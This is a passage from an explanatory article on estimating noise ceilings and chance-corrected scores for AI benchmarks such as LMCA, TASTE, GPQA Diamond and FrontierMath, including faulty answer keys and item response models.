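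The designers' wording supports the second reading. Cooper and colleagues describe 85 as the score they expect from a model that gives maximally good ratings, which they say they estimated from agreement between experts. This describes the ideal judge's score after correction. A small doubt remains because they did not publish the calculation with the announcement. If the figure is uncorrected, LMCA's ceiling would be about 92, and the whole index's ceiling would be about 95 instead of 91.

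The number of raters per argument matters less, because most arguments have only one. If an ideal judge's scores correlate at 0.85 with a single rater's, the extra ratings in the dataset could raise the correlation to about 0.87.

Chance in which 52 critiques were chosen matters more. If a single pair of raters correlated at 0.72 on 52 independent critiques, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.56 to 0.83, which would put the ideal judge's correlation between 0.75 and 0.91. Having four to six raters narrows this range somewhat. But they all rated the same critiques, and several of those attack the same position, so the ceiling of 85 is probably uncertain by at least a few points in each direction.

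### Noise ceilings

Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they compare a theory's predictions with recordings of brain activity, which differ from person to person. They call the best score any theory could reach on such data a *noise ceiling*. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili et al., 2014) describes how to estimate its lower and upper bounds.

The lower bound is the average correlation between each person's data and the mean of everyone else's. It is too low because the mean of the others still contains some noise. The upper bound is calculated the same way, except that the mean includes the person being compared. It is too high because each person's own noise is then on both sides of the comparison.

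Four raters who correlate with each other at 0.72, as LMCA's would if 0.85 is the corrected figure, give a lower bound of 0.80 and an upper bound of 0.89. The ideal judge's 0.85 lies between them. With twenty such raters, the bounds narrow to 0.84 and 0.86. Publishing both bounds would let readers see how much the ceiling depends on having a small panel.

A different method splits the raters into halves. *The Grounding Gap* (2026), which compares how people and language models understand abstract words, used responses from about 30 people for each of 354 words, sorted into categories. For each word, the researchers split the people into two random halves, correlated the halves' results, and repeated this 1,000 times. They used the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate the figure for the full panel, which was 0.924 for 235 abstract words. As a check, they calculated the same quantity from the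 variation among individual responses and got 0.941.

The two methods agree well, but both estimate the correlation between this panel and another of the same size, which is a reliability. A model that knew exactly how people in general respond could reach a higher correlation with this panel, √0.924, or 0.96. The difference is under four points with 30 people per word, but mistaking a reliability for an ideal judge's score causes a larger error with one or two raters per item, as on LMCA.

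The ceiling is calculated differently when the labels are categories. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, studied texts that people had labelled with emotions. If 60% of people would call a text angry, the best guess at a random person's label is "angry", which is right 60% of the time. The ceiling is the share of people who would choose each text's most popular label, averaged over all the texts.

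Nobody knows what share of all people would choose each label. GoEmotions, the main dataset in the study, has labels from an average of 3.4 people per text. Suppose half of all people would call a text angry and the other half would call it sad, so its true ceiling is 50%. Three people will all give the same label a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise. The most popular label's share is then 100% or 67%, for an average of 75%. Using these observed shares in the formula would therefore set the ceiling 25 points too high on average.

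Inoshita tried several corrections for this bias, and the results depended heavily on the correction. With seven classes of emotion, the estimated ceiling on accuracy ranged from 61% to 74%. The estimated share of one classifier's errors that were unavoidable ranged from 38% to 103%. A share over 100% would mean that the classifier had made fewer errors than is possible, and Inoshita treats such a result as a warning that something is wrong with the estimate. The only claim that held under every correction was that at least about a third of the errors were unavoidable.

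Two of Inoshita's precautions would suit other benchmarks. One is to estimate the ceiling from some of the raters and score the model against the rest, because using the same people for both builds their accidental errors into the ceiling. The other is to separate careless labels from real differences of opinion. If careless labels are counted as differences of opinion, the ceiling looks too low, and a model that could still improve a lot may seem to have reached it. Inoshita also cites a 2022 simulation by Richie and colleagues, which showed that agreement between annotators is not an upper limit on a model's score.

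### When the raters share a bias

Every method so far assumes that raters make mistakes independently. If they all make the same mistake on an item, they agree, and the item looks reliable.

Suppose safety researchers share a set of opinions about what makes a good proposal, and each follows those opinions on 87% of pairs, with independent slips on the rest. Any two of them agree 77% of the time. If the shared opinions are always right, the labels are 87% right, as calculated earlier. Now suppose the shared opinions are right on only 80% of pairs, perhaps because the whole field overrates a fashionable technique. A label is then right if its author followed a correct opinion or slipped away from a wrong one:

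0.87 × 0.80 + 0.13 × 0.20 = 72%

The ideal judge now scores 72%. A model that has only learned the field's opinions scores 87%, because it matches the label whenever the researcher didn't slip. The researchers agree with each other 77% of the time in both cases, and we couldn't tell from their ratings alone which case is real. Training a model to score higher on this test would teach it to imitate the researchers, including where they were wrong.

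The danger is greater when the raters have similar backgrounds. TASTE's ten researchers came through two organisations, and Baig and colleagues acknowledge that the ten may not represent the field. On LMCA, Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments, and her co-authors gave most of the other ratings in the 2025 version.

One person's peculiar tastes are a smaller problem for the ceiling, because colleagues who don't share them will disagree, which lowers the estimate. But they can still distort what a benchmark rewards. One researcher supplied 38 of TASTE's 92 labels, so a model could raise its score by learning that researcher's preferences. A model that learned them thoroughly could outscore an ideal judge who knew only which proposals were better.

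The most direct test for bias within a group of experts is to bring in experts from elsewhere. Suppose the ratings of two experts from the same group correlate at 0.72, whichever group they belong to, while those of two experts from different groups correlate at 0.60. Random error lowers both correlations by the same factor, so dividing 0.60 by 0.72 cancels it and gives 0.83 as the correlation between the two groups' underlying views. A correlation of 1 would mean that the groups see the arguments alike, and a lower one would show that at least one group has a bias of its own, though not which. The test would not detect biases common to both groups.

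A model can learn to match a set of expert ratings more closely from little training data. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes training Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small language model, on LMCA's expert ratings and testing it on critiques it had not seen. On one division of the data, the model's score on LMCA's earlier ranking loss fell from 0.111 to 0.053 after training on only 262 critiques.

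Some of this improvement probably comes from better judgment. Of 58 model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, the untrained model rated 29% at 0.9 or higher, and the trained model rated none that high. A different panel is unlikely to have sided with the untrained model on many of these. The improvement also held when the researchers had the critiques reworded, so the model had not just memorised turns of phrase.

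Rewording can't rule out a shared bias, though. A rater who undervalues appeals to intuition will undervalue them in any wording, and a model trained on that rater's ratings may learn to do the same. A better check would be to compare the trained model with experts who supplied none of the training ratings. If the gain were much smaller against these experts, part of what the model had learned would be the original raters' preferences.

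### Whether contested questions have an ideal answer

A more basic objection is that a contestable question may have no correct rating. The formulas would still produce a number, but their "ideal judge" would just be the average opinion of many similar raters. If experts disagree about consciousness or free will after decades of careful thought, calling that average the truth seems unjustified.

Cooper and colleagues argue that people can judge arguments more objectively than conclusions. They point out that few large philosophical debates have ended in agreement, but both sides often accept that certain arguments matter, which is why textbooks teach them. A well-specified context makes arguments even easier to judge, because it shows the rater which considerations the position already covers.

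Their rating test gives this reply some support. After discussion, the raters reduced the vast majority of their large disagreements to 0.3 or less. In one case they largely agreed on the strength of a critique despite holding opposite views on whether its conclusion was true. This is what we would expect if judging an argument is separate from judging its conclusion. But the raters knew each other's reasons by then, and people from another philosophical tradition might not have agreed so closely.

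Of the three large disagreements that remained, one was about how to read a text and another was about how much of a critique the original position had already taken into account. The latter arose over a proposal to relocate households until every district matches the country's ethnic proportions. A critic replied that people have a right to choose where they live, and four raters gave that reply overall marks of 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70. A rater will find the reply weak if they think any supporter of relocation must already have weighed this right, and strong if they think the author forgot about it. A longer position text might resolve the disagreement.

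The third would be harder to settle. The position is that lack of money doesn't reduce a person's freedom, because only other people's actions can do that. The critic compares someone born without legs to someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and finds it strange to call only the second person unfree. One rater gave this critique 0.35, and three others gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. The critique works only if the reader shares the critic's intuition, and more context won't change whether they do. Cooper and colleagues admit that their own intuitions influenced such ratings, though they found this a much smaller cause of disagreement than differences of interpretation.

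They also found that ratings between about 0.2 and 0.8 are hard to determine precisely. When two raters differed by less than 0.3 in this range, they sometimes couldn't find any reason. Near the ends of the scale, even the difference between 0.01 and 0.1 usually had an explanation. The idea of an ideal rating therefore seems reasonable for arguments that clearly succeed or fail. In the middle of the scale, the ideal rating may be no more than the average of what thoughtful people would say, and the ceiling there is a limit on how well their ratings can be predicted.

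Inoshita defines every ceiling relative to a particular group of annotators, their instructions, the context they see and the labels they can choose. By this definition, a ceiling of 85 on LMCA means that a perfect predictor of the considered opinion of people like its raters would score about 85. A better judge than these people could score lower, because if the judge noticed a flaw in an argument that the whole panel had missed, the correct low mark would count as an error.

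The causes of disagreement on TASTE suggest how often its questions have a right answer. Baig and colleagues had a model classify the disagreements in the recorded discussions.

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems will behave | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
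| One researcher did not know relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal should answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Better reading, clearer writing and more background knowledge could remove roughly a third of these disagreements, so it makes sense to call that third errors. The 21% that come from different priorities may have no right answer. If seven in ten researchers prefer one proposal because they put novelty first, and the other three prefer its rival, a judge can match a random researcher's label at most 70% of the time, by siding with the majority.

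Disagreements about how techniques will behave have right answers, but nobody knew them when the researchers wrote their labels. Experiments could later show that a technique most of the researchers trusted doesn't work. A judge who had foreseen this would have picked the other proposal and been marked wrong.

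## Rescaling scores between guessing and the ceiling

Claude Fable 5 scored 60% on TASTE, where guessing scores 50%. On a test with four options per question, where guessing scores only 25%, the same 60% would be a much better result. A *chance-corrected score* puts both results on one scale, with guessing at 0 and a perfect score at 1 or 100. If *s* is the raw score and *c* the chance level,

corrected score = (*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

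If the ceiling is 100%, a raw score of 60% rescales to 47 out of 100 when the chance level is 25% (0.35 / 0.75), but to only 20 when the chance level is 50% (0.10 / 0.50).

Suppose a pupil knows a share *w* of the answers and guesses the rest. The expected score is then *w* + (1 − *w*) × *c*, and solving for *w* gives the formula above. If this assumption holds, a pupil who scores 60% on a four-option test knows about 47% of the answers.

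A faulty answer key changes the top of the scale. A pupil who knows everything now scores only the ceiling, *u*. The expected score becomes *w* × *u* + (1 − *w*) × *c*, and

position between chance and ceiling = (*s* − *c*) / (*u* − *c*)

The teacher's quiz has a chance level of 25% and a ceiling of 80%, so a mark of 70% is 60 on the first scale and 82 on the second. A pupil who shared both of the teacher's mistakes and got 100% would score 136 on the second scale, so that scale doesn't stop at 100.

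### School tests, raters and leaderboards

Exam boards used a similar correction, called formula scoring, long before anyone tested language models. A right answer earns one mark, a wrong answer to a question with *k* options loses 1/(*k* − 1) of a mark, and a blank earns nothing. Until 2016 the SAT, an American college entrance test, took off a quarter of a mark for a wrong answer to a five-option question. A guesser gains one mark a fifth of the time and loses a quarter of a mark otherwise, so the average gain from guessing is zero.

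On ten four-option questions, six right answers and four wrong ones earn 6 − 4/3 = 4.67 marks, the same 47% as before. The two methods give different results when someone leaves questions blank. A pupil who gets five questions right and skips the other five scores 50% under formula scoring, but only 33% if the grader counts blanks as wrong and corrects the total afterwards.

In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen applied the idea to pairs of raters. His statistic, *kappa*, uses the share of items on which the raters agree as the score. The chance level is the share on which they would agree if each gave answers at their usual rates without looking at the items. If two raters each answer "yes" 90% of the time, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, so 91% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.5. If each answered "yes" half the time, the same 91% would give a kappa of 0.82. The 77% agreement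 between TASTE's researchers corresponds to a kappa of about 0.54, taking chance agreement as 50%.

Leaderboards need the correction when they average benchmarks with different chance levels. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* introduced it for the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on six benchmarks. Four of the six received the correction, which *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) calls an anti-guessing correction, because most of their questions are multiple choice. By raw average, the two hardest benchmarks were a set of competition mathematics problems and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. After the correction, the two hardest were the mathematics problems and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, because most models had scored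 close to the 25% expected from guessing on GPQA.

Readers need to know whether a score is rescaled or raw, because the same drop can look larger on the rescaled scale. Hugging Face noted that Llama 3 70B had a rescaled score of 19.67 on GPQA and its instruction-tuned version only 4.92, a drop of about 15 points. In raw accuracy, the drop is about 11 points, from 39.8% to 28.7%.

To show that the correction can change a ranking, Hugging Face invented two models and gave them one open-answer test and one two-option test.

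| | Open-answer test | Two-option test | Raw average | Corrected average | Corrected average, negatives set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 52 | 26 | 2 | 2 |
| Model B | 10 | 40 | 25 | −5 | 5 |

Hugging Face's leaderboard counts any score below chance as zero. In this example, that rule alone puts model B ahead, with an average of 5 (last column). Model A leads under the plain formula.

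Setting negative corrected scores to zero makes sense if model B's 40% was bad luck. But the rule raises unlucky scores without lowering lucky ones, so guessers average slightly above zero. On 198 four-option questions, the size of GPQA's most widely used subset, a guesser's expected corrected score rises from 0 to about 1.6. The rule also hides reliably below-chance scores, which can indicate a faulty answer key or a misleading cue.

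### Questions with different numbers of options

Some benchmarks mix tasks or questions with different chance levels. The tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, another benchmark on the leaderboard, have 2 to 19 options, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). A raw score of 50% rescales to 0 on a two-option task and to 47 on a 19-option one. In *Raw results to normalized results*, a user, Ilyasch2, asked how to handle such benchmarks, and the leaderboard's team explained that each task needs its own chance level.

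The team didn't do this for the questions within MMLU-Pro. It corrected the total as if every question had ten options, but another user, ekurtic, pointed out in *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense* that about 17% have between three and nine. The true chance level is therefore between 10.2% and 14.0%, and a random guesser would get a corrected score of between 0.2 and 4.4 instead of 0. The team agreed and said it had assumed ten options for consistency. ekurtic proposed correcting each group of questions with the same number of options and then averaging the groups. The groups need to be weighted by size, because a plain average would give a handful of three-option questions as much weight as the 83% with ten options.

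Fan, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *MUSEBENCH*, get the same result by correcting every question separately. Their benchmark has 4,016 questions about the intentions behind creative choices in film, visual art, stage performance and games. Those with a single right answer have four to eight options. If *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a question with *k* options scores

(*a* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

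A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1/(*k* − 1), where *k* is the number of options. The penalty is the same as in formula scoring: −0.33 with four options and −0.14 with eight. The benchmark's score is the average over these questions.

Rescaling each question separately gives more weight to questions with fewer options, because the gap between a right and a wrong answer becomes *k*/(*k* − 1), where *k* is the number of options. Suppose a test has 50 four-option and 50 eight-option questions. One model gets 30 of the first group and 20 of the second right, while another gets 20 and 30. Both have 50% raw accuracy, but the first scores 39.0 and the second 37.1. This is odd, because a right answer is weaker evidence of knowledge when there are fewer options. Subtracting the average chance level of 18.75% from the total and then rescaling gives both models 38.5. Both methods put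 guessing at 0 and a perfect score at 100, and their results differ little unless some questions have only two or three options.

On the single-answer questions, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest corrected score of any model, 68.6, compared with 91.0 for human experts and 0.02 for a simulated guesser. Another model, GLM-4.5V, scored −4.3 on the questions about games.

Fan and colleagues did not correct scores on questions with several right answers, where a model must pick the exact set and random guessing scores 6.0%. Video-XL-2 scored a respectable 29.9 on the single-answer questions but only 0.1% on these, perhaps because it kept choosing one option. The correction would turn its 0.1% into −6.3, which would be a poor measure of its knowledge of art.

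### What the correction leaves alone

Rescaling can't change the order of the models on a test with one chance level, because the formula subtracts the same number from every score and divides by the same number. All differences grow by the same factor. Relative error rates stay the same too, so if one model makes half as many mistakes as another, its corrected score is half as far from 100.

Rescaling changes relative growth rates. If a model family improves from 30% to 35% on a four-option test, its raw score rises by a sixth, but its corrected score doubles from 6.7 to 13.3. Both descriptions are correct, but "doubled" sounds more impressive than five more right answers per hundred questions.

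The correction changes averages over several tests because it changes how much each test counts. One raw point is worth 2 corrected points on a two-option test, 1.33 on a four-option test and 1 on a test where guessing never works. A model's lead on two-option tests therefore adds more to its average after the correction than before.

Correcting for guessing multiplies both the lead over chance and the standard error by 1/(1 − *c*), so it adds no information. On TASTE, Fable 5's lead grows from 10 points to 20 and the standard error of a guesser's score grows from 5.2 to 10.4, so the lead is still 1.9 standard errors.

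Using the ceiling as well adds a second source of uncertainty. If TASTE's ceiling is 87%, Fable 5 is 27% of the way from guessing to the ceiling. That figure rises to 37% if the ceiling is 77% and falls to 21% if the ceiling is 98%. Anyone publishing a score on this scale needs to include the assumed ceiling so that readers can recalculate the score when a better estimate appears.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

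Cooper and colleagues put random guessing at 0 on their index. LMCA needs no correction for this, because the expected correlation from guessing is already 0. DTBench needs one because guessing scores 40%, according to Epoch AI, which would add 8 points to the index if left uncorrected. The announcement of the index gives no formula, but the usual one converts Fable 5's 98% to (98 − 40) / (100 − 40), or 96.7%. With this formula, ten more points of raw DTBench accuracy add about 3.3 points to the index, while ten more points on the corrected scale add two.

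The ceiling of the index is the weighted average of the ceilings of its parts. With 85 for LMCA, estimated from agreement among experts, and 100 for each of the others,

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

Because chance is 0, Claude Opus 5's score of 73.6 is 81% of the way from guessing to the ceiling of 91 (73.6 / 91). Rescaled the same way, the published margin of 2.1 points becomes 2.3.

Each one-point change in LMCA's ceiling changes the index's ceiling by 0.6 points. If LMCA's true ceiling were 92, the index's ceiling would be about 95, and Opus 5 would be 77% of the way from guessing to the ceiling. If LMCA's ceiling were 75, the low end of the rough range for a single pair of raters, the index's ceiling would be 85, and Opus 5 would be at 87%. Uncertainty about the ceiling therefore affects the rescaled score more than random error in the original score does.

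Another method is to divide each part's score by its own ceiling and then take the weighted average. For an index score of 73.6, this gives between 79.5 and 82.6, depending on which parts the points came from, provided that no part's score exceeds its ceiling. The choice of method makes little difference in this case.

For LMCA, dividing a model's score by the ceiling gives its correlation with the ideal ratings, if the errors in the experts' marks are unrelated to the model's ratings. Under that assumption, the model's correlation with the experts' marks is its correlation with the ideal ratings multiplied by 0.85, so a model that scored 68 would correlate with the ideal ratings at 0.68 / 0.85, or 0.80. Psychologists call this division the correction for attenuation.

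Cooper and colleagues kept 100 as the top of the scale and reported the ceiling of 91 beside it. They gave no reason, but there are several plausible ones. A score of 100 has a definite meaning on each part, such as perfect agreement with the human ratings on LMCA. The 91 depends on an estimate from about 50 arguments, and if it were the top of the scale, each new estimate would change every published score. The designers also plan to add benchmarks, which could move the ceiling again. However, someone who sees only the chart may read the 26.4 points between Opus 5 and 100 as room for improvement, when about a third of that distance is probably noise in the human ratings.

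Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from 59 benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index sets guessing to 0 and, where Epoch AI knows a benchmark's error rate, the highest possible score to 1. For the old version of FrontierMath, it uses error rates of 43% for Tiers 1–3 and 40% for Tier 4, which put the ceilings at 57% and 60%.

GPT-5.5's score shows the risk of rescaling this way. With a ceiling of 57%, OpenAI's figure of 51.7% for the old Tiers 1–3 becomes 91%. Yet Fable 5, a stronger model on these problems, scored only 87% on the corrected version. The sound problems may have been easier than the faulty ones, and the test set-ups may have differed. The 57% ceiling may also have been too low, because models could match the old key on some of the problems that Epoch AI later corrected. Epoch AI reduces this risk by ignoring a model's old score when it also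 has a new one.

### Models that do not guess evenly

The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random among all the options, but real models often do neither. Suppose a model knows 20% of the answers on a four-option test, and on each of the rest it rules out two wrong options and guesses between the remaining two. It scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%, and its corrected score is 47, the same as for a model that knows 47% of the answers and guesses at random on the rest. The corrected score is still a fair measure of how far the model beats guessing, but it overstates the share of answers the model knows.

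Models also have a bias towards certain answer positions. Fan and colleagues analysed the answers of 28 models to 1,407 single-answer questions with at least five options. The models chose option A 30.9% of the time, although A was correct on only 15.9% of the questions. This bias has little effect on the chance level because Fan and colleagues had shuffled the options. A model that always chose A would score 15.9%, which is within the 12.5% to 20% range expected from uniform random guessing among five to eight options.

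Refusals and badly formatted answers lower a score. Epoch AI notes that some models score below the guessing level because they get no credit for answers that aren't in the required format. A model that guessed at random and misformatted half its answers would average 12.5% on a four-option test, or −17 after the correction.

### Estimating both limits from the answers

Item response models avoid the assumption of even guessing by estimating how guessers actually fare on each question. The Rasch model, which Truong and colleagues used to find suspicious questions, is the simplest of them. Its curve runs from 0 for very weak models to 1 for very strong ones. A four-parameter version lets both ends move:

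P(right answer) = *c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + e^−*a*(*θ* − *b*))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates weaker from stronger models. The lower limit *c* is the chance that a very weak model gets the mark, and the upper limit *d* is the chance that a very strong one does. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) call *c* the guessing rate and *d* the feasibility.

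A sound four-option question might have a lower limit of 0.25 and an upper limit of 1. On the teacher's question about Australia, which is wrongly keyed to Sydney, weak pupils might match the key 60% of the time and strong pupils never. The lower limit is then 0.6 and the upper limit 0, so the curve falls as ability rises. The average lower limit over all questions estimates the benchmark's chance level, and the average upper limit estimates its ceiling.

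*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* describes such a fit for 114 models and 19,164 questions. About 64% of the questions had an upper limit above 0.999, while 151 had one below 0.001. Questions whose keys appeared wrong tended to have low upper limits, while sound questions had limits near 1 even when they were hard. Fixing every lower limit at the even-guessing rate hurt the detection of wrong keys more than any other restriction in the study. This supports the objection to assuming even guessing, since a tempting wrong option can pull weak models' scores well below that rate.

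These statistical models need a lot of data, because a question's lower limit can be estimated only from weak AI models and its upper limit only from strong ones. If 20 of the 114 AI models are too weak to know the answer to a question, its lower limit has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the true value behind an estimate of 25% could easily be 10% or 40%. In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite three earlier studies to support the view that guessing parameters are usually poorly identified, meaning that very different values fit the answers almost equally well.

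Zhou and colleagues had 41,871 questions but only twelve models, so they had just twelve right-or-wrong results per question to estimate its four parameters. When they refitted their statistical model on random subsets of the questions, the new lower limits correlated with the original ones at 0.83 to 0.88 and the upper limits at 0.90 to 0.94. The estimates therefore don't depend much on which other questions are in the set, but a different twelve models might still have produced different limits.

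The panel of models must be varied as well as large, because the formula treats their answers as independent after accounting for ability. For the audit of 114 models, the researchers dropped any model whose results were too close to another's, but still consider the effective number to be below 114. If all the strong models choose the same plausible wrong option, the estimated upper limit drops even though the answer key is right. Researchers can't distinguish this from a faulty question using the answers alone, so the average upper limit is a ceiling for models like those in the panel, and an ideal answerer might do better.

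Fei and colleagues model how each language model guesses, using a constant preference for certain positions and a fallback pattern that takes over when a question is too hard for it. Fitting this to 189 language models and 31,554 questions takes roughly 308,000 parameters. Its predictions of whether a language model would get an unseen question right were correct 84.0% of the time, a modest gain over the 82.3% for the ordinary four-parameter version. The method requires the probability that a language model assigns to every option, which some companies' interfaces reveal only in part. Fei and colleagues also had the language models answer without reasoning first, so the guessing habits they measured may not carry over to models that reason before answering.

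With less data, designers can set the limits beforehand and estimate only ability and difficulty. *The NCRI domains* (2026) does this for an index of how well models reason without writing out any steps. It gives each difficulty level its own lower limit, even though the questions are not multiple choice. For 14 problems whose answers are whole numbers from 1 to 20, the limit is 28.6%, because a model that always gave the same answer could get four of them right.

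Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a similar shortcut for whole benchmarks. Epoch AI rescales the scores and then fits a curve from 0 to 1, so any mistake in an assumed ceiling affects the fit. It includes a model only if at least four of its rescaled scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9, because scores near either end are weak evidence of ability.

All of these curves would need major changes before they could replace the expert ratings behind LMCA's ceiling of 85, because they predict right and wrong answers and LMCA has only ratings.

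## What it means when models reach or pass an estimated limit

People use "ceiling" for the score of human experts, for a forecast of what current models can solve, and for the score an ideal answerer would get on a benchmark with faulty items. Only the last is a ceiling in the sense used so far. A model shows ability by scoring higher than the experts, but a score above the ideal answerer's usually means that somebody misjudged the faults or that the model gained marks without properly solving the questions.

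### Passing the experts on GPQA

Rein and colleagues built GPQA from four-option questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry, then asked other people to answer them. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts who held or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field scored 65%. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, only nine points above guessing, although they spent over 30 minutes per question on average and could use the web freely.

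The 74% figure estimates the share of questions with one defensible answer, though people often quote it as a corrected score for the experts. The experts disagreed with the key on 35% of the questions. In a quarter of those cases they later described a mistake of their own, so their disagreement was no evidence against the question. Adding these cases to the 65% where they agreed with the key gives 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.35, or about 74%. This is closer to a ceiling than to a human baseline. The estimate is probably too low, since experts must also have made mistakes that they didn't recognise.

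Most published scores are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, the expert validators answered each of these questions correctly, and at most one of three non-experts did. This selection guarantees that the non-experts score no more than 33% on Diamond and that the experts score higher than they did on the full set. A score of 70% on Diamond therefore doesn't show that a model beats experts who scored 65% on the full set. A fair comparison would need new experts to answer the Diamond questions.

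The strongest models now score so far above both estimates of expert accuracy on GPQA, 65% and 74%, that the difference between the estimates hardly matters. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out. On Vals AI's leaderboard of 1 September 2026, 105 of 138 models scored above 65% and 87 scored above 74%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 95.45%. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models.

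### A forecast of what models could jointly solve

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) estimated a different limit. The best single run had solved 29% of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. But a model that fails a problem once may solve it on another attempt, so Epoch AI ran the same models repeatedly and counted the problems they solved at least once.

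| Runs | GPT-5 | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 27% |
| 2 | 35% | 34% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% |
| 32 | 46% | not run |

Each doubling of the number of runs added about one percentage point less than the doubling before it. GPT-5's last doubling added 1.5 points, so the next should add about 0.5 and later ones almost nothing. ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web, gained 4 points from its last doubling and might gain another 6 (3 + 2 + 1) from further doublings.

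Together, the models that Epoch AI had run had solved 165 problems, or 57%. Epoch AI added 7 percentage points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and a guessed 6 points for the other models. The total of 70% assumes that none of these gains would overlap, so the true limit was probably lower.

As a check, Epoch AI picked ten unsolved problems and had GPT-5 try each of them 100 more times. It solved none. This rules out a large supply of problems that GPT-5 could solve with a little more luck, but not problems it would solve only very rarely. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts. With 100 attempts at each of ten such problems, it would solve none 38% of the time.

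The method also requires a benchmark on which guessing scores almost nothing. On a four-option test, a random guesser with 32 attempts at each question would pick the keyed answer at least once on practically every question.

This forecast was about the models of October 2025, so no later model could prove it wrong. Epoch AI also projected that a single model would reach 70% in the first half of 2026, which later models could test. On the original problems, GPT-5.5 had reached only 51.7% in April. The projection looks about right if one counts Claude Fable 5's 87%, but that score was on version 2, for which Epoch AI had changed the problems.

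In its forecast, Epoch AI had allowed for faults in 10% of the problems and concluded that another 20% were too hard for the models of the time. In the revision, it corrected or removed 43% of the problems and left 57% unchanged. The models had together solved 57% as well. If no model could match a faulty answer key, the models of 2025 had already solved almost every sound problem at least once. Models can match some faulty keys, so this is not exactly right, but many of the 125 unsolved problems were probably faulty rather than too hard. Epoch AI could check this by comparing the unsolved problems with those it corrected or removed.

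### Is 95% above GPQA Diamond's ceiling?

Diamond's ceiling depends on how many of its 198 questions are faulty and how often an ideal answerer would still match the key on those questions. Daily News' *Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken* describes an independent audit of GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MMMU-Pro, which combines text with images. The auditor found that up to 12% of the questions had formatting errors, wrong keys or several valid answers. Leading models scored around 98% on cleaned versions of the three benchmarks. The auditor concluded that scores on Diamond had stalled at 92% to 93% because of faulty questions.

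Eleven models on Vals AI's leaderboard have since scored above 93%, so that level was not a firm limit. The 12% is also a maximum across several sets of questions, and Daily News gives no separate figure for Diamond.

If that estimate did apply to Diamond, about 24 questions would be faulty, and an ideal answerer who never matched their keys would score 88%. Thirty-six models have scored higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score is equivalent to 189 right answers, so even if it answered all 174 sound questions correctly, it must have matched the key on at least 15 of the 24 faulty ones. Random guessing among four options would do that about once in 9,000 tries. Either Diamond has fewer faulty questions than this, or something other than chance led the models to the keyed answers on those questions.

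The way Rein and colleagues selected the questions suggests a lower error rate, but leaves a wide range of possible values. If 26% of the full set is faulty and experts match a faulty key a quarter of the time, as guessers would, they must get 79% of the sound questions right to score 65% overall. Two independent experts would then both match the key on 62% of sound questions and 6% of faulty ones, so only 3.4% of the selected questions would be faulty. But an expert may share the question writer's misconception. If experts match a faulty key half the time, the faulty share rises to 15%.

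Model answers give another rough estimate of the ceiling. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* applied its statistical screen to 165 Diamond questions and found six suspicious ones, on which weak models answered almost at random while strong models chose the same option, which the key marks wrong. One asks for the most common sources of hard-to-spot errors in genomics, on which specialists could reasonably disagree. If all six keys were wrong, the ceiling would be about 96%, just above the best score. However, good trick questions produce the same pattern, and the audit treated all of GPQA's keys as correct because non-specialists couldn't judge them. The screen would also have missed any wrong key that matches the strong models' answers.

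A very capable model could score 95% on a benchmark with a few faulty questions. That score is hard to explain if two dozen questions are faulty, unless the model's answers matched the answer key on most of them.

When a score does exceed an estimated ceiling, each possible explanation calls for a different test.

| Explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| Reviewers called sound questions faulty | Have new experts review the flagged questions, with one of them defending the key |
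| The model matched faulty keys by luck | Compare the number of matches with what guessing would produce |
| The model made the same mistake as the author | Read its reasoning, then give it a corrected question where that mistake leads to a different answer |
| The model had memorised the answers | Change the numbers in the questions, or write new questions of the same kind |

*From Small to Large* (2026) used the first of these tests on medical exam questions. One AI reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, flagged 136 of 612 questions without seeing any model's answers. A second reviewer, told to defend the published key, accepted 125 of the flags. At least 11 flags were therefore doubtful, and counting them would have made an estimated ceiling slightly too low.

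The same audit shows why agreement among models can't replace the review. On 94 of the questions that all twelve tested models missed, at least eight models chose the same wrong option. The reviewers found a fault in 59 of these questions, and in 45 of them the second reviewer's answer matched the models'. In the other 35, the reviewers upheld the answer key, so the models had probably made the same mistake. The reviewers were also AI models and may have shared some of those mistakes, so the true number of shared mistakes could be higher than 35.

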